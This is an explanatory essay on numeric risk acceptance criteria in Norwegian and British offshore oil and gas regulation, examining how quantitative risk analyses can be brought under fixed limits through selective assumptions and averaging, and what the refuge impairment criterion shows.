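# Do fixed numeric risk limits encourage manipulation of quantitative risk analyses?

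## What are numeric risk acceptance criteria, and who sets them offshore?

A numeric risk acceptance criterion is an upper limit on the calculated risk of an activity. Offshore oil and gas companies use such limits to judge whether a platform protects the people on board well enough against fires, explosions, blowouts and capsizes. These accidents are too rare for a company to measure its risk by counting them, so it carries out a quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which uses data, models and assumptions to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. The company then compares the result with the limit.

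Specialists disagree about what that comparison does to the analysis. Critics say a fixed number leads analysts to adjust their assumptions until the result passes, while defenders say nobody can hold a company to account without one. The argument is oldest in Norway, where the industry had tied its risk analyses closely to acceptance criteria for more than two decades when *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry* (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the dilemmas of the practice. It is still going on. In 2020 the Norwegian safety regulator commissioned a report on the limits from the consultancy Proactima. The risk analyst Jan Erik Vinnem thought the report superficial in places and wrote a supplement, *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance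 limits?") (Vinnem, 2021), in which he considered dropping the limits altogether and advised against it.

### From a leak to a number

In July 1988, hydrocarbon leaking on the British platform Piper Alpha vaporised, mixed with air and exploded. The explosion damaged the safety systems. Fires spread and ruptured high-pressure gas pipelines, which fed the fires until much of the platform collapsed into the sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. A QRA traces possible chains of events like this one and assigns a frequency or probability to each step.

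*A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations* (Spouge, 1999), a handbook sponsored by British, Norwegian, American and Canadian regulators and four oil companies, describes the usual order of work. Analysts first list the hazards and choose a manageable set of failure cases, such as a small, medium or large hole in a given pipe. They estimate how often each will occur, largely from historical accident records. Then they model how fast the gas or oil escapes, how the cloud disperses, whether it ignites, and whether the fire escalates to other equipment. Next they estimate the effect on people. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives criteria for when an exposure impairs or kills in *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore*. Analysts also model the evacuation, because people who survive the first fire may still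 die on the way to shelter or in a lifeboat.

The arithmetic is simple, and an invented example shows it. Suppose a platform always has 100 people on board, and its compressor module has a large gas leak once in 100 years, or 0.01 times a year. One such leak in twenty ignites, which makes 0.0005 ignited leaks a year. In four cases out of five the crew and the shutdown systems contain the fire and one person dies. In the fifth case the fire escalates and ten people die. The expected number of deaths per year from this leak is then

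$$0.0005 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10) = 0.0014.$$

For the platform as a whole, analysts add up such terms over every initiating event $i$ and every course $j$ that the accident may take once the release has ignited:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_i f_i \, p_i \sum_j q_{ij} N_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the leak frequency, $p_i$ the probability of ignition, $q_{ij}$ the probability of that course of events, and $N_{ij}$ the number of deaths in it. The industry calls this sum the potential loss of life. Analysts make separate calculations for accidents that do not begin with a leak, such as ship collisions, structural failures, helicopter crashes and ordinary workplace accidents, and add the results to the sum.

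Because the terms are multiplied together, a judgement that changes any one of them changes the result in proportion. Halving the ignition probability, for example, halves the leak's contribution. Analysts had a lot of room for judgement when Spouge wrote. The British and Norwegian rules specified what a risk assessment had to contain but not exactly how to do it, and much of the data was confidential. He described the field as "to a large extent a do-it-yourself activity". HSE has since added its own guidance on offshore risk assessment, but companies still choose the method.

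### Four measures and one duty

The same scenarios can give quite different-looking numbers, depending on what the analyst adds up.

The **fatal accident rate (FAR)** is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. In the example, 100 people on board all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so the leak adds about 0.16 to the platform's FAR. The FAR depends on which hours are counted, and Norwegian practice counts every hour on board, including sleep. Vinnem converts the 27.8 million working hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020 into 55.5 million hours of exposure, because each twelve-hour shift comes with twelve hours off duty on board.

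**Individual risk** is the probability that a particular worker dies within a year. It depends on how long that worker spends offshore, which gives the conversion:

$$\text{individual risk per year} = \frac{\text{FAR} \times \text{hours offshore per year}}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Nearly all Norwegian operators chose an average FAR limit of 10. For a worker who spends 2,920 hours a year offshore, that equals an individual risk of about 2.9 in 10,000 a year. Those hours are a third of the year, for instance two weeks on board followed by four at home. For the same worker, an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year corresponds to a FAR of about 34. Counting only the hours on shift would double the FAR for the same risk of death, so comparing two published figures requires first checking which hours each one counts.

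Both measures can hide a high risk to a few people behind a low average. For example, a maintenance worker in the process area does not face the same risk as a cook in the living quarters. Both countries ask companies to look separately at the people most exposed.

The **temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF)** is the calculated number of times per year that an accident makes the temporary refuge unable to protect the people in it. A temporary refuge is the protected place where people shelter until the accident is under control or they evacuate. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required a British operator to describe its refuge, the routes to and from it, the means of evacuation, and the facilities inside for monitoring the incident. If the refuge in the example fails in half of the escalated fires, the leak adds 0.0005 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000 a year,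 to the TRIF.

That sum doesn't include the number of people on board or their hours. HSE's circular to its inspectors, *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, therefore requires a figure per calendar year, after HSE found that some companies had scaled theirs down to the days when somebody was on board. Exposure time may still be used in calculating individual risk.

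**Loss of a main safety function** is a Norwegian measure similar to TRIF but broader. A main safety function is one that must survive an accident, such as the load-bearing structure or the escape routes, and the measure is how often per year accidents destroy such a function.

These last two measures have no fixed conversion to the risk of death, which is easy to overlook in Britain because the customary upper limits for individual risk and for TRIF are both 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose a refuge fails at that rate, a given worker is on board a third of the time, and half of the people on board die when it fails. The worker's risk from refuge failure is then about 1 in 6,000 a year, and changing any of those assumptions changes it. Analysts therefore tend to report several measures. Crawley, Grant and Green (1995), consultants who wanted a quick way to rank early design options, used individual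 risk for each occupation, TRIF, and potential loss of life from construction to abandonment.

**ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a duty with no pass mark. The company must keep reducing risk unless the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the gain. According to HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025), the company must subtract any savings from that cost, for instance on replacing plant. The disproportion must always be gross, but HSE does not define "gross".

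HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* came closer to setting a number. It valued a life at £1 million and observed that the offshore industry typically used about £6 million, to allow for uncertainty and for accidents that kill many people. HSE treated that factor of six as a minimum. In the invented leak example, a better detection system that halves the expected deaths saves 0.0007 lives a year, or 0.0175 over 25 years. At £6 million a life, the company should install it if it costs less than about £105,000. HSE wants such calculations used cautiously, to support engineering judgement. But the 0.0007 comes from the QRA, so a company that decides what is ALARP this way depends on the same assumptions as one that checks its result against a limit.

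### Norway: companies set their own limits

The Norwegian figure also followed a disaster. The accommodation platform Alexander Kielland capsized in 1980, and the next year the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then the safety regulator, issued guidelines for judging the safety of new platform concepts. By Vinnem's account, this was the first time the authorities brought risk analysis into the development of new platforms. The guidelines set a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 a year, and designers could disregard any type of accident rarer than that. The cut-off applied to the frequency of accidents and did not limit a worker's risk of death.

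The duty on companies to choose limits of their own followed in 1991, when new regulations required the operator of a field to establish safety goals and acceptance criteria. A reform in 2001 merged fourteen sets of regulations into four and left this duty practically unchanged. The text now in force is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, part of the Management Regulations. The operator, or the company that runs a mobile facility, must set criteria for

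- the personnel as a whole, and groups exposed to particular risk
- loss of main safety functions
- acute pollution
- damage to third parties.

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority treats each criterion as an upper limit in its guidance to the section. Under this guidance, a company may not use a risk calculation to set aside a specific requirement of safety law, and it must consider further risk reduction even when the calculated risk is within the limit.

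The state requires a risk limit but leaves the company to set the number. Vinnem traces this to the Framework Regulations, which make the licensees and the operator responsible for safe operation. He writes that this led to the common view that the authorities cannot define tolerable risk themselves and can only require companies to do so. He doesn't accept that view, and he found Proactima's statement of it hard to understand.

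Norway lets companies set their own limits for the risk to personnel, but the state sets some hard requirements. Vinnem points to its criteria for the loads that structures and marine systems must withstand without the collapse of a main safety function. These limit the risk to people indirectly, because such collapses account for most of the accidents that could kill many at once. The state also sets technical minimums that apply regardless of the results of a risk analysis. The best known are the requirements for free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and for the sizing of firewater systems.

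Vinnem knows of no other industrialised country with such explicit requirements for offshore risk criteria, although Ghana has copied them.

### Britain: a ceiling, with ALARP below it

The British regime resulted from Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006) restates his central recommendation that the operator or owner of every installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. A safety case is a written demonstration that the company has identified its major accident hazards, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them. An installation cannot operate unless HSE has accepted its safety case.

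The Norwegian guidelines of 1981 dealt with platforms that were still being designed. In contrast, Cox (1990) pointed out that the British sector already had well over 100 major platforms that might need assessing after they were built, when many design changes are no longer possible.

British law does not require a company to set acceptance criteria, and since the 2005 regulations it has not specifically required a QRA either. The company may use quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative methods, but must explain its choice. The numbers come from HSE policy, chiefly *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risk into three regions, from highest to lowest: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE would rule out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, and would allow one in the tolerable region if its risk is ALARP. It would not usually ask for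 further risk reduction in the broadly acceptable region.

The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk is an individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. For both groups, the broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million a year. HSE proposed the limit for workers in its document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, the first version of which came out in February 1988, some months before Piper Alpha. In its offshore principles, HSE reports that 1 in 1,000 is the maximum the offshore industry has typically used. The same number is the "generally accepted" threshold of intolerability for TRIF.

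That wording is loose for a legal limit. HSE calls the figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", and allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue for exceptional reasons. It also says that "these limits rarely bite", since most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the actual death rate in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564. A single year's death rate may not include the rare disasters that a QRA is meant to capture, so this figure doesn't prove that every platform was far below the limit.

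Vinnem's report gives different British figures: an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for existing installations and 1 in 1,000 for new ones. This looks like a mistake, because it would allow a new platform ten times the risk of an old one, even though designers have the most freedom to remove hazards before a platform is built. HSE uses the two numbers as separate limits for the public and for workers.

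His comparison of the two regimes is more useful on documentation. A British company must document the risk-reducing measures it considered, including those it rejected, and its plan for carrying out the rest. Norwegian companies also have an ALARP duty, under section 11 of the Framework Regulations, but they have to document much less. Britain, however, lacks Norway's minimum technical requirements for selected critical barriers.

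### Three questions that the debate mixes up

People arguing about "the limit" often mix up three questions: who chose the number, who calculated the risk, and what happens to a company whose result exceeds the limit. The answers differ between the two countries, and in Norway they also differ from one limit to another.

| | Norway, risk to personnel | Britain, individual risk and TRIF |
|---|---|---|
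| Who sets the number? | The operator, because the regulations require it to | HSE policy and accepted industry practice |
| Who does the calculation? | The operator or its consultants | The operator or its consultants |
| What follows from a result above the limit? | The result breaches the operator's own upper limit; section 9 and its guidance name no penalty | HSE can refuse the safety case; near the TRIF threshold, inspectors ask for a review and for risk reduction |

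The middle row matters most for the charge of manipulation. In both countries, the company that would pay for a stronger wall or a relocated refuge also controls the assumptions that determine whether it needs one. This is true whether the company or the regulator sets the number.

Who sets the limit also affects an operator's incentive to manipulate the analysis. A British operator that finds the limit too strict can only change the design or the analysis. A Norwegian operator can also choose its own limit for risk to personnel, and can make it so generous that its designs pass without changes to either. It then has little reason to manipulate the calculation, but the limit does little to protect anyone.

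In Britain, ALARP still applies below the ceiling, and a Norwegian company must consider further risk reduction after it has met its own criteria. If companies and regulators took those duties as seriously as the limit, an analyst would gain little by moving a result from slightly above the limit to slightly below it. Vinnem thinks that in Norway they often do not, and that all parties seem to have settled for "good enough" instead of continuous improvement, though this is his judgement as an observer and he gives no measurements. To the extent that he is right, meeting the limit, and therefore choosing assumptions that achieve it, benefits a company more than the regulations intend.

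## How can an analysis be brought under a fixed limit?

A company whose platform exceeds a risk limit can change the platform or the calculation. Changing the calculation is often easier because a QRA multiplies uncertain inputs, so modest changes to several of them compound.

Take an invented platform with a TRIF limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. Its analysts expect 0.05 serious gas leaks a year. They put the probability of ignition at 0.08, the probability that the fire then escalates at 0.4, and the probability that an escalated fire impairs the temporary refuge at 0.9:

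$$0.05 \times 0.08 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.00144$$

At 1.44 in 1,000, the platform fails. The analysts look at their inputs again. Newer leak records support a frequency of 0.04, and another ignition model gives 0.07. A closer study of how long the fire would burn brings the escalation probability down to 0.35, and a less strict definition of impairment gives 0.8:

$$0.04 \times 0.07 \times 0.35 \times 0.8 = 0.000784$$

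The platform now passes at 0.78 in 1,000, although it has not been physically modified. Any three of the changes to the analysis would have been enough, but no one or two would. The largest, to the leak frequency, only brings the result down to 1.15 in 1,000 on its own.

None of the changes exceeds 20%, and the analysts could defend each of them. But if they had instead raised every input by the same amount, the result would have been 2.43 in 1,000.

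Both revised results are within a factor of two of the original, which counts as good agreement in this field. In *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments*, Crawley, Grant and Green checked their quick method against detailed QRAs of ten Shell and BP installations. They found that the two usually agreed to within a factor of two and called this encouraging "given the usual error bands associated with QRA". They also acknowledged that it is somewhat subjective to judge the factors that decide whether a fire impairs the refuge, such as explosion protection and the refuge's position.

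### Choosing the data and the ignition model

The leak frequency depends on which years of records the analyst uses, because offshore leaks have become rarer. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) reported only four hydrocarbon leaks on the Norwegian shelf in 2023. Dropping the older years can greatly lower the frequency. For centrifugal pumps, the average leak frequency over a recent ten-year period was about 30% of the average over the whole record.

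An analyst may reasonably drop the older years of leak data if the platform's equipment and maintenance resemble those of the newer years. This is not reasonable if the platform is worn and its own leak history looks like the older record, or if the analyst picks whichever period gives the lowest figure for each type of equipment. Short periods also leave few leaks to count. If four leaks occur in a year, the long-run yearly average could plausibly be anything from about one to ten. Lloyd's Register (2018) had a much firmer basis because it compiled Norwegian leak data from 17 years of records, from 2001 to 2017, and used equipment counts from the QRAs of 84 installations.

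The choice of ignition model gives an analyst even more room to change the result. Fossan concluded in *Explosion risk on offshore and onshore facilities* that the difference between available ignition models can be larger than the uncertainty in any other part of a quantitative risk analysis. He advised companies to study the model's effect in detail wherever the analysis shows a high frequency of fires and explosions.

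There are often good reasons to develop new ignition models. A 2006 review for the Energy Institute found that the usual method of reading the ignition probability off the size of the release was too simple and in some situations too pessimistic. In Norway, Lloyd's Register (2018) described the MISOF model, which followed the earlier OLF and JIP models. A company can legitimately switch to a newer model because the model represents the platform's ignition sources better, provided that the company uses it for every area of the platform, including those where the estimated risk goes up. Running all the available models and reporting the lowest result is not legitimate, even though each model has respectable authors. A mandatory standard method would remove this choice.

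### Deciding when the fire spreads and the refuge fails

A fire escalates if it heats a neighbouring pipe or vessel for long enough to rupture it. The analyst therefore compares how long the steel lasts with how long the fire burns.

Suppose an unprotected pipe can withstand a fire for twelve minutes, and the fire burns for ten minutes after the operators start venting the gas to the flare. If they start after one minute, the fire is out after eleven and the pipe survives. If they start after five, the pipe ruptures. An analyst who enters a single reaction time can therefore remove the rupture from the analysis by shortening that time by a few minutes. The shorter time is legitimate if the company has automated the valves or can show from drills that its crews are that fast. Otherwise, the analyst should use a range of reaction times and give each a probability.

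The definition of impairment raises a different problem, because it determines which events count toward the calculated frequency. HSE publishes survivability criteria, which give the exposure people can withstand with a negligible chance of dying and without losing the ability to escape, and fatality criteria, which give the exposure that kills. For a 30-minute exposure to carbon monoxide, the survivability level is 500 parts per million, while 1,900 parts per million kills about half of those exposed.

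The effect on a refuge can be large. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* sets out a calculation that starts from a pressure test, which shows how quickly outside air leaks in, and then works out how much smoke or gas accumulates and what it does to people. In a simplified version, where the incoming smoke mixes evenly with clean air in the refuge, the time to reach a critical concentration $c^*$ is

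$$t = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(1 - \frac{c^*}{c_0}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is the concentration outside and $\lambda$ is the number of air changes per hour. Suppose the smoke outside contains 3,000 parts per million of carbon monoxide and the refuge has 0.35 air changes an hour. The air inside reaches 500 parts per million after 31 minutes, but takes nearly three hours to reach 1,900. If people need the refuge for an hour, it fails by the first criterion and holds by the second, in the same fire. A full calculation would also track the dose, since carbon monoxide accumulates in the blood.

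The fatality criteria are appropriate for estimating deaths but not for impairment, because people in a refuge have to be able to think, manage the emergency and leave. HSE accepts criteria other than its own if the company justifies them clearly and adequately.

An analyst can also narrow the definition by leaving out a way the refuge can fail, such as heat stress. HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* presents a separate model for heat stress, which can incapacitate people even when the walls keep smoke out. The model is deliberately simple so that an analyst can quickly see what extra insulation would achieve or how much an uncertain input matters.

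A company may also take credit for protection that it has not built yet. In one of Crawley and colleagues' fictitious cases, a modern platform had a TRIF of 1.1 in 1,000 after three new satellite fields were connected to it. Adding subsea isolation valves, which stop a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform, reduced this to 0.82 in 1,000. A company deciding whether to buy the valves needs both numbers. It can also fairly present the lower one as the risk after installation, if it has committed the money and set a date. But if it reports 0.82 as the current risk, it passes while the people on board are still exposed to the higher risk, and it continues to pass even if it later cancels the valves.

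### Averaging over years, people and categories

Some adjustments leave the accident model alone and change only what the analyst divides by or adds up.

One way to bring an analysis under a limit is to change the unit of time. HSE caught companies scaling the TRIF of part-time platforms down to the days when somebody was on board, but averaging over years can also mislead. Suppose a platform has a TRIF of 3 in 1,000 in a year of heavy drilling and 0.6 in 1,000 in each of the next 24 years. Its lifetime average is 0.7 in 1,000, so it passes, even though its TRIF in the drilling year is three times the limit. The lifetime average is a reasonable way to compare two designs for the same field, but it doesn't show whether people should be on board during the drilling.

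Averages over people work in a similar way. Imagine twenty workers in the process area with a FAR of 18, and twenty elsewhere on board with a FAR of 5, all with the same hours. Their average is 11.5, which exceeds the limit of 10 that most Norwegian operators chose. The company then brings in sixty more people with a FAR of 5:

$$\frac{20 \times 18 + 80 \times 5}{100} = 7.6$$

The platform now passes, but nobody on it is safer. The process workers still have a FAR of 18, and the expected number of deaths per year has gone up by about 65% because more people are exposed. The average still correctly measures the hourly risk to a randomly chosen person on board, but it is misleading when the company uses it to judge the process workers' risk. This is why the Norwegian rules also require criteria for groups exposed to particular risk. Those criteria help only if the company groups workers by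 exposure. If it groups the process workers with the catering staff, the group's average will again understate the process workers' risk.

A limit on individual risk prevents this kind of averaging but allows another, which specialists call salami slicing. Suppose a job carries a 1 in 500 chance per year of killing whoever does it. A worker doing it alone faces a risk above the British limit of 1 in 1,000. If four workers share the job equally, each faces a risk of 1 in 2,000 from it, but the average number of deaths stays the same. Rotation does protect workers against hazards such as heat, where a short exposure may do no lasting harm, but it doesn't make an explosion less likely to kill the person who is there.

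Splitting accidents into categories can hide risk if the limit applies to each category separately. The Norwegian cut-off of 1 in 10,000 a year applied to each type of accident, so whether a risk exceeded it could depend on how the analyst defined a type. If severe fires happen 3 times in 10,000 years, they are well above the cut-off. But if the analyst lists fires in six modules as six types of accident, each happens 0.5 times in 10,000 years and the designers may ignore all six. Analysts have good reasons to split a total, since a fire in the compressor module calls for different protection from one at the wellheads. The split does no harm as long as somebody adds up the parts and compares the sum with a limit for the total.

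### Picking the best of several analyses

An analysis can also pass by luck, and a company that keeps trying will get lucky more often.

Suppose the true risk is twice the limit and that analyses scatter around it lognormally: the natural logarithm of the result has a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the true risk, with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. A typical analysis is then wrong by a factor of about 2.7, as often upwards as downwards. The chance that one of them comes out below the limit is

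$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{1}\right) = 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the company commissions $n$ independent analyses and submits the lowest, its chance of passing is $1 - (1 - 0.24)^n$, or 57% with three analyses and 75% with five. Every analyst may have worked honestly. But any result that passes has understated the risk by at least half.

These figures overstate the effect because they are calculated as if the errors were independent. Analysts use the same leak databases and drawings, and often the same software, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The last column of the table shows the effect if half of the variance comes from errors that all the analyses share.

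| Number of analyses | Chance of passing, independent errors | Chance of passing, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 56% |

The sigma of 1 is also an assumption. If a standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, a single analysis passes 16% of the time, and the best of five independent analyses passes 58% of the time. There is little evidence on the real scatter, although *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study* (2021) found that a widely used risk model for offshore platforms gave subjective results, and warned users to be vigilant when setting risk targets for inspection and maintenance.

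Even when a company orders only one report, the analyst can rerun the same model with another ignition correlation, then with another data period, and keep the lowest result. These reruns cost very little, but they share most of their inputs, so each adds less chance of a lower result than a fresh analysis would.

### Falsification, selective adjustment and honest refinement

The word "manipulation" covers conduct of very different kinds, and the evidence needed to prove it differs too.

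**Falsification** means the analyst enters something they know is untrue, such as a fire wall that does not exist or half the real number of flanges. An inspector can prove it by comparing the input with the platform.

**Selective adjustment** means revising assumptions only where doing so lowers the result, and stopping once the result is under the limit. Every input may be defensible. The bias comes from the assumptions the analyst did not revisit, so an inspector who checks the revised inputs one at a time will find nothing wrong.

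**Honest refinement** means replacing an input because a better one has become available, whether the result rises or falls. For example, the Norwegian offshore industry had for about a decade estimated leak frequencies with a model that dates from 2005. Equinor, the largest Norwegian operator, concluded from experience that the model needed a thorough revision, and hired several consultancies to build a replacement that operators and consultants could accept as the standard for the whole Norwegian shelf. Like any operator, Equinor has an interest in low risk estimates, but changing a model for the whole shelf is a poor way to bring one particular platform under the limit.

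Even so, a company can use an honestly refined model selectively, adopting it only for platforms that fail under the old one. A useful test is to ask whether the analyst would have made the change if the platform had already passed. The final report usually doesn't contain the answer, because it presents the chosen inputs but not the order in which the analyst tried them.

Analysts have a serious defence against the charge of selective adjustment. They often begin with pessimistic inputs, because a rough, cautious calculation takes little work and is enough if the platform passes. If it fails, they substitute realistic inputs, so most revisions lower the estimated risk even when nobody is manipulating the result. HSE recommends a "cautious best estimate", since optimistic values understate the risk and pessimistic ones can impose unreasonable costs. In its circular on the TRIF, HSE allows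 a company to recalculate with less conservative assumptions if it documents, justifies and explains them, but not to "merely re-calculate TRIF downwards with no justification".

That defence works if the first analysis was pessimistic throughout. Most analyses probably also contain some optimistic assumptions, such as that a deluge system always starts or a crew always follows the procedure. An analyst who corrects only the pessimistic inputs ends up with an estimate below the true risk. HSE's requirement for a justification stops the crudest recalculations, but it does little against selective adjustment, because each change comes with a justification.

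Unintentional mistakes can also bring an analysis under the limit. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to contrast good practice with pitfalls that the regulator had come across in industry. A mistake can raise or lower the calculated risk, but people look harder for the ones that raise it. If a units error puts a platform over the limit, the team will recheck the spreadsheet, whereas an error that puts it under the limit gives the result everyone was hoping for and may stay in the safety case for years.

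### Who pays, and why the work stops at the limit

The operator pays for both the analysis and any changes it shows to be necessary, and the changes can cost much more. Crawley and colleagues put the cost of space on an offshore platform at around £2,000 per square metre, against about £5 for land onshore, and found that projects without an early risk analysis tended to need expensive corrections late in the design. They estimated that a detailed QRA takes a few months' work. Repeating the calculations is therefore cheap compared with moving a refuge away from the process equipment. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Safety in numbers* points out that the leak frequency alone directly affects decisions about safety barriers and the cost of building and running a facility.

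A consultancy may want to help the operator because it would like the next contract. It also has reason to resist pressure from the operator, because its name is on the report and investigators will read it if there is a fire on the platform. Which motive is stronger probably varies from firm to firm, and knowing who pays isn't enough to tell whether a given analysis favoured the operator.

People usually want a low risk figure, and a pass/fail limit also gives them a point at which to stop. Suppose an analyst has ten doubtful assumptions, and correcting five would raise the result while correcting the other five would lower it. If the platform fails, the client wants to know whether the calculation was too harsh, so the analyst starts with the five corrections that might help. If three of them are enough to pass, the analyst stops and leaves the other seven assumptions unchanged. If the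 platform passes at the first attempt, the analyst may not examine any of them. In both cases, nobody has to decide to suppress the five corrections that would raise the result for them to be left out.

People gain less by stopping just under the limit if they treat it as approximate. Crawley and colleagues did this with their result of 1.1 in 1,000. Because HSE had described its figure as "order of" and their own method was coarse, they used the result to show where to concentrate on reducing risk, rather than concluding that the risk was intolerable. This leaves much less reason to shave 1.1 down to 0.98. But the same reasoning has to apply below the limit. If a method is accurate to a factor of two, a result of 0.82 is also compatible with a true value above 1 in 1,000. A company that uses the uncertainty only to excuse results that are slightly too high has in practice raised the limit.

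In economics, Goodhart's law states that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, formulated it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, and the usual source is the reprint in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. He was describing central banks that targeted the money supply to steer the economy and found that the relationships they relied on broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded the law into its more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

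Platforms with better layouts and fewer leaks get lower calculated risks in a QRA, so a low number is evidence that a platform is safe. Once a company needs a particular number, it can reach it by improving the platform or by adjusting the inputs to the analysis. The more companies adjust the inputs, the weaker that evidence becomes.

However, Goodhart's law is a weak basis for accusing anyone of manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation, not deeper analysis. The law suggests the direction of the effect but not its size, so we would need to check the records to learn how much offshore limits have distorted risk analyses.

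Selective adjustment would produce a cluster of results just below the limit, but so would honest designers who add fire protection until the platform passes and then stop spending. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need earlier drafts of the analysis to check whether the platform had changed between them or only the assumptions.

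## What does the British refuge criterion show?

The clearest British evidence is HSE's circular about companies that reduced a platform's temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) by counting only the days when somebody was on board. These companies had to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, which has an odd legal status because HSE introduced it as a starting point and expected companies to replace it.

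### A temporary benchmark

Most of the Piper Alpha victims died of asphyxiation in the accommodation block. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), Pape, head of safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, argued that many of these deaths might have been avoidable. People needed protected escape routes and confidence that the block would survive for a certain time.

Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended a "temporary safe refuge" for this purpose. Cullen mostly left open how companies should use QRA, but for the refuge he wanted a calculation showing that it met "acceptance standards". The first attempt to set those standards came in the draft regulations and guidance that went out for consultation in February 1992.

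People close to the draft described its number in different ways. In *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards*, Hurst, Bellamy and Wright summarised it as a requirement that the frequency of refuge failure be ALARP and in any event no greater than 1 in 1,000 a year. Pape described ALARP as the basic criterion and wrote that HSE would "in general" expect a result below 1 in 1,000. Like Pape, Hurst worked for HSE, and both papers appeared in the same symposium volume. The difference matters to a company with a result of 1.1 in 1,000, which would break a fixed limit under the first description but only miss HSE's general expectation under Pape's.

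HSE's criterion also included a one-hour minimum for the time allowed for people to gather, assess the situation, decide what to do and, if necessary, evacuate. Pape defines a refuge as failing if conditions inside become deadly before people have had time to do this. A company had to show that an hour was enough for its own platform or use a longer time, and it needed a very strong justification for a shorter one.

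The choice of endurance time can decide whether a platform passes. Suppose fires that threaten the refuge happen four times in 1,000 years, a fifth of them make it deadly within an hour, and another fifth do so during the second hour. The TRIF is then 0.8 in 1,000 a year for an endurance time of one hour and 1.6 in 1,000 a year for two hours.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* require a description of the refuge but set no numeric criterion for it. The first guidance to the regulations included one, but later guidance replaced it with a broader test of refuge integrity.

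Pape had said in advance that the number was provisional. HSE intended to produce criteria only for the refuge, as "some initial benchmarks" until companies set their own. That would have brought Britain close to the Norwegian arrangement. But when HSE later wrote to its inspectors about TRIF, it still used 1 in 1,000 as the threshold of intolerability. It cited no regulation for the figure and called it generally accepted.

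The 1992 papers contain several arguments against relying on a number alone. Mansfield, writing as a risk assessor in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, foresaw that numerical criteria would sometimes conflict with the principle of reasonable practicability, although he thought that most cases would have a solution that satisfied both. A hypothetical old platform might have a TRIF of 1.2 in 1,000 when every remaining improvement would cost far more than it is worth. It would satisfy ALARP but fail the numerical criterion. Another platform, at 0.9 in 1,000, might meet the criterion even though a cheap improvement is still available.

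Pape himself was concerned about what companies would think the calculation was for. He stressed that QRA was meant to help the operator reduce risk, "not simply to satisfy some target imposed from outside". For example, it could compare automatic with manual operation or identify the equipment on which safety most depends. He also wanted companies that hired outside analysts to use the results in their own decisions.

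Both men gave reasons to expect the first TRIFs to be too high. Mansfield warned that analysts would have to borrow data from onshore plants, and that this would "almost certainly" make some assessed risks unrealistically high. Pape hoped that companies would choose pessimistic assumptions when in doubt, and reported that HSE had begun collecting records of offshore hydrocarbon releases. As those records accumulated, many honest recalculations should have produced lower figures. A general fall in TRIFs after 1992 would therefore be weak evidence of manipulation.

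HSE has also published guidance on the physical condition of refuges. Its *Offshore information sheets* include one from 2006 on testing fire dampers and refuge pressurisation, and one from 2008 on detecting gas at ventilation inlets. Whether a damper closes does not depend on which ignition model the company's analysts prefer.

### What the number left out

A TRIF can also mislead when nobody has adjusted it. Hurst and colleagues asked whether the refuge calculation should account for how well a company manages safety. Analysts commonly use average failure rates, which reflect average management. An analyst who uses these rates will give two platforms with identical equipment the same TRIF, even if only one crew checks carefully for gas before cutting into a pipe.

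The omission could be large. Hurst and colleagues found that QRAs did not explicitly model human and managerial factors. In the accident records they studied from onshore plants, these factors had influenced at least 37% of ignitions after pipework leaks and 46% after vessel leaks. The researchers were developing an audit of companies' safety management, whose score could modify the inputs to the risk calculation. This would let the result reflect real differences between companies, but it would also add another uncertain multiplier, and a company close to the limit would have an interest in getting a good score.

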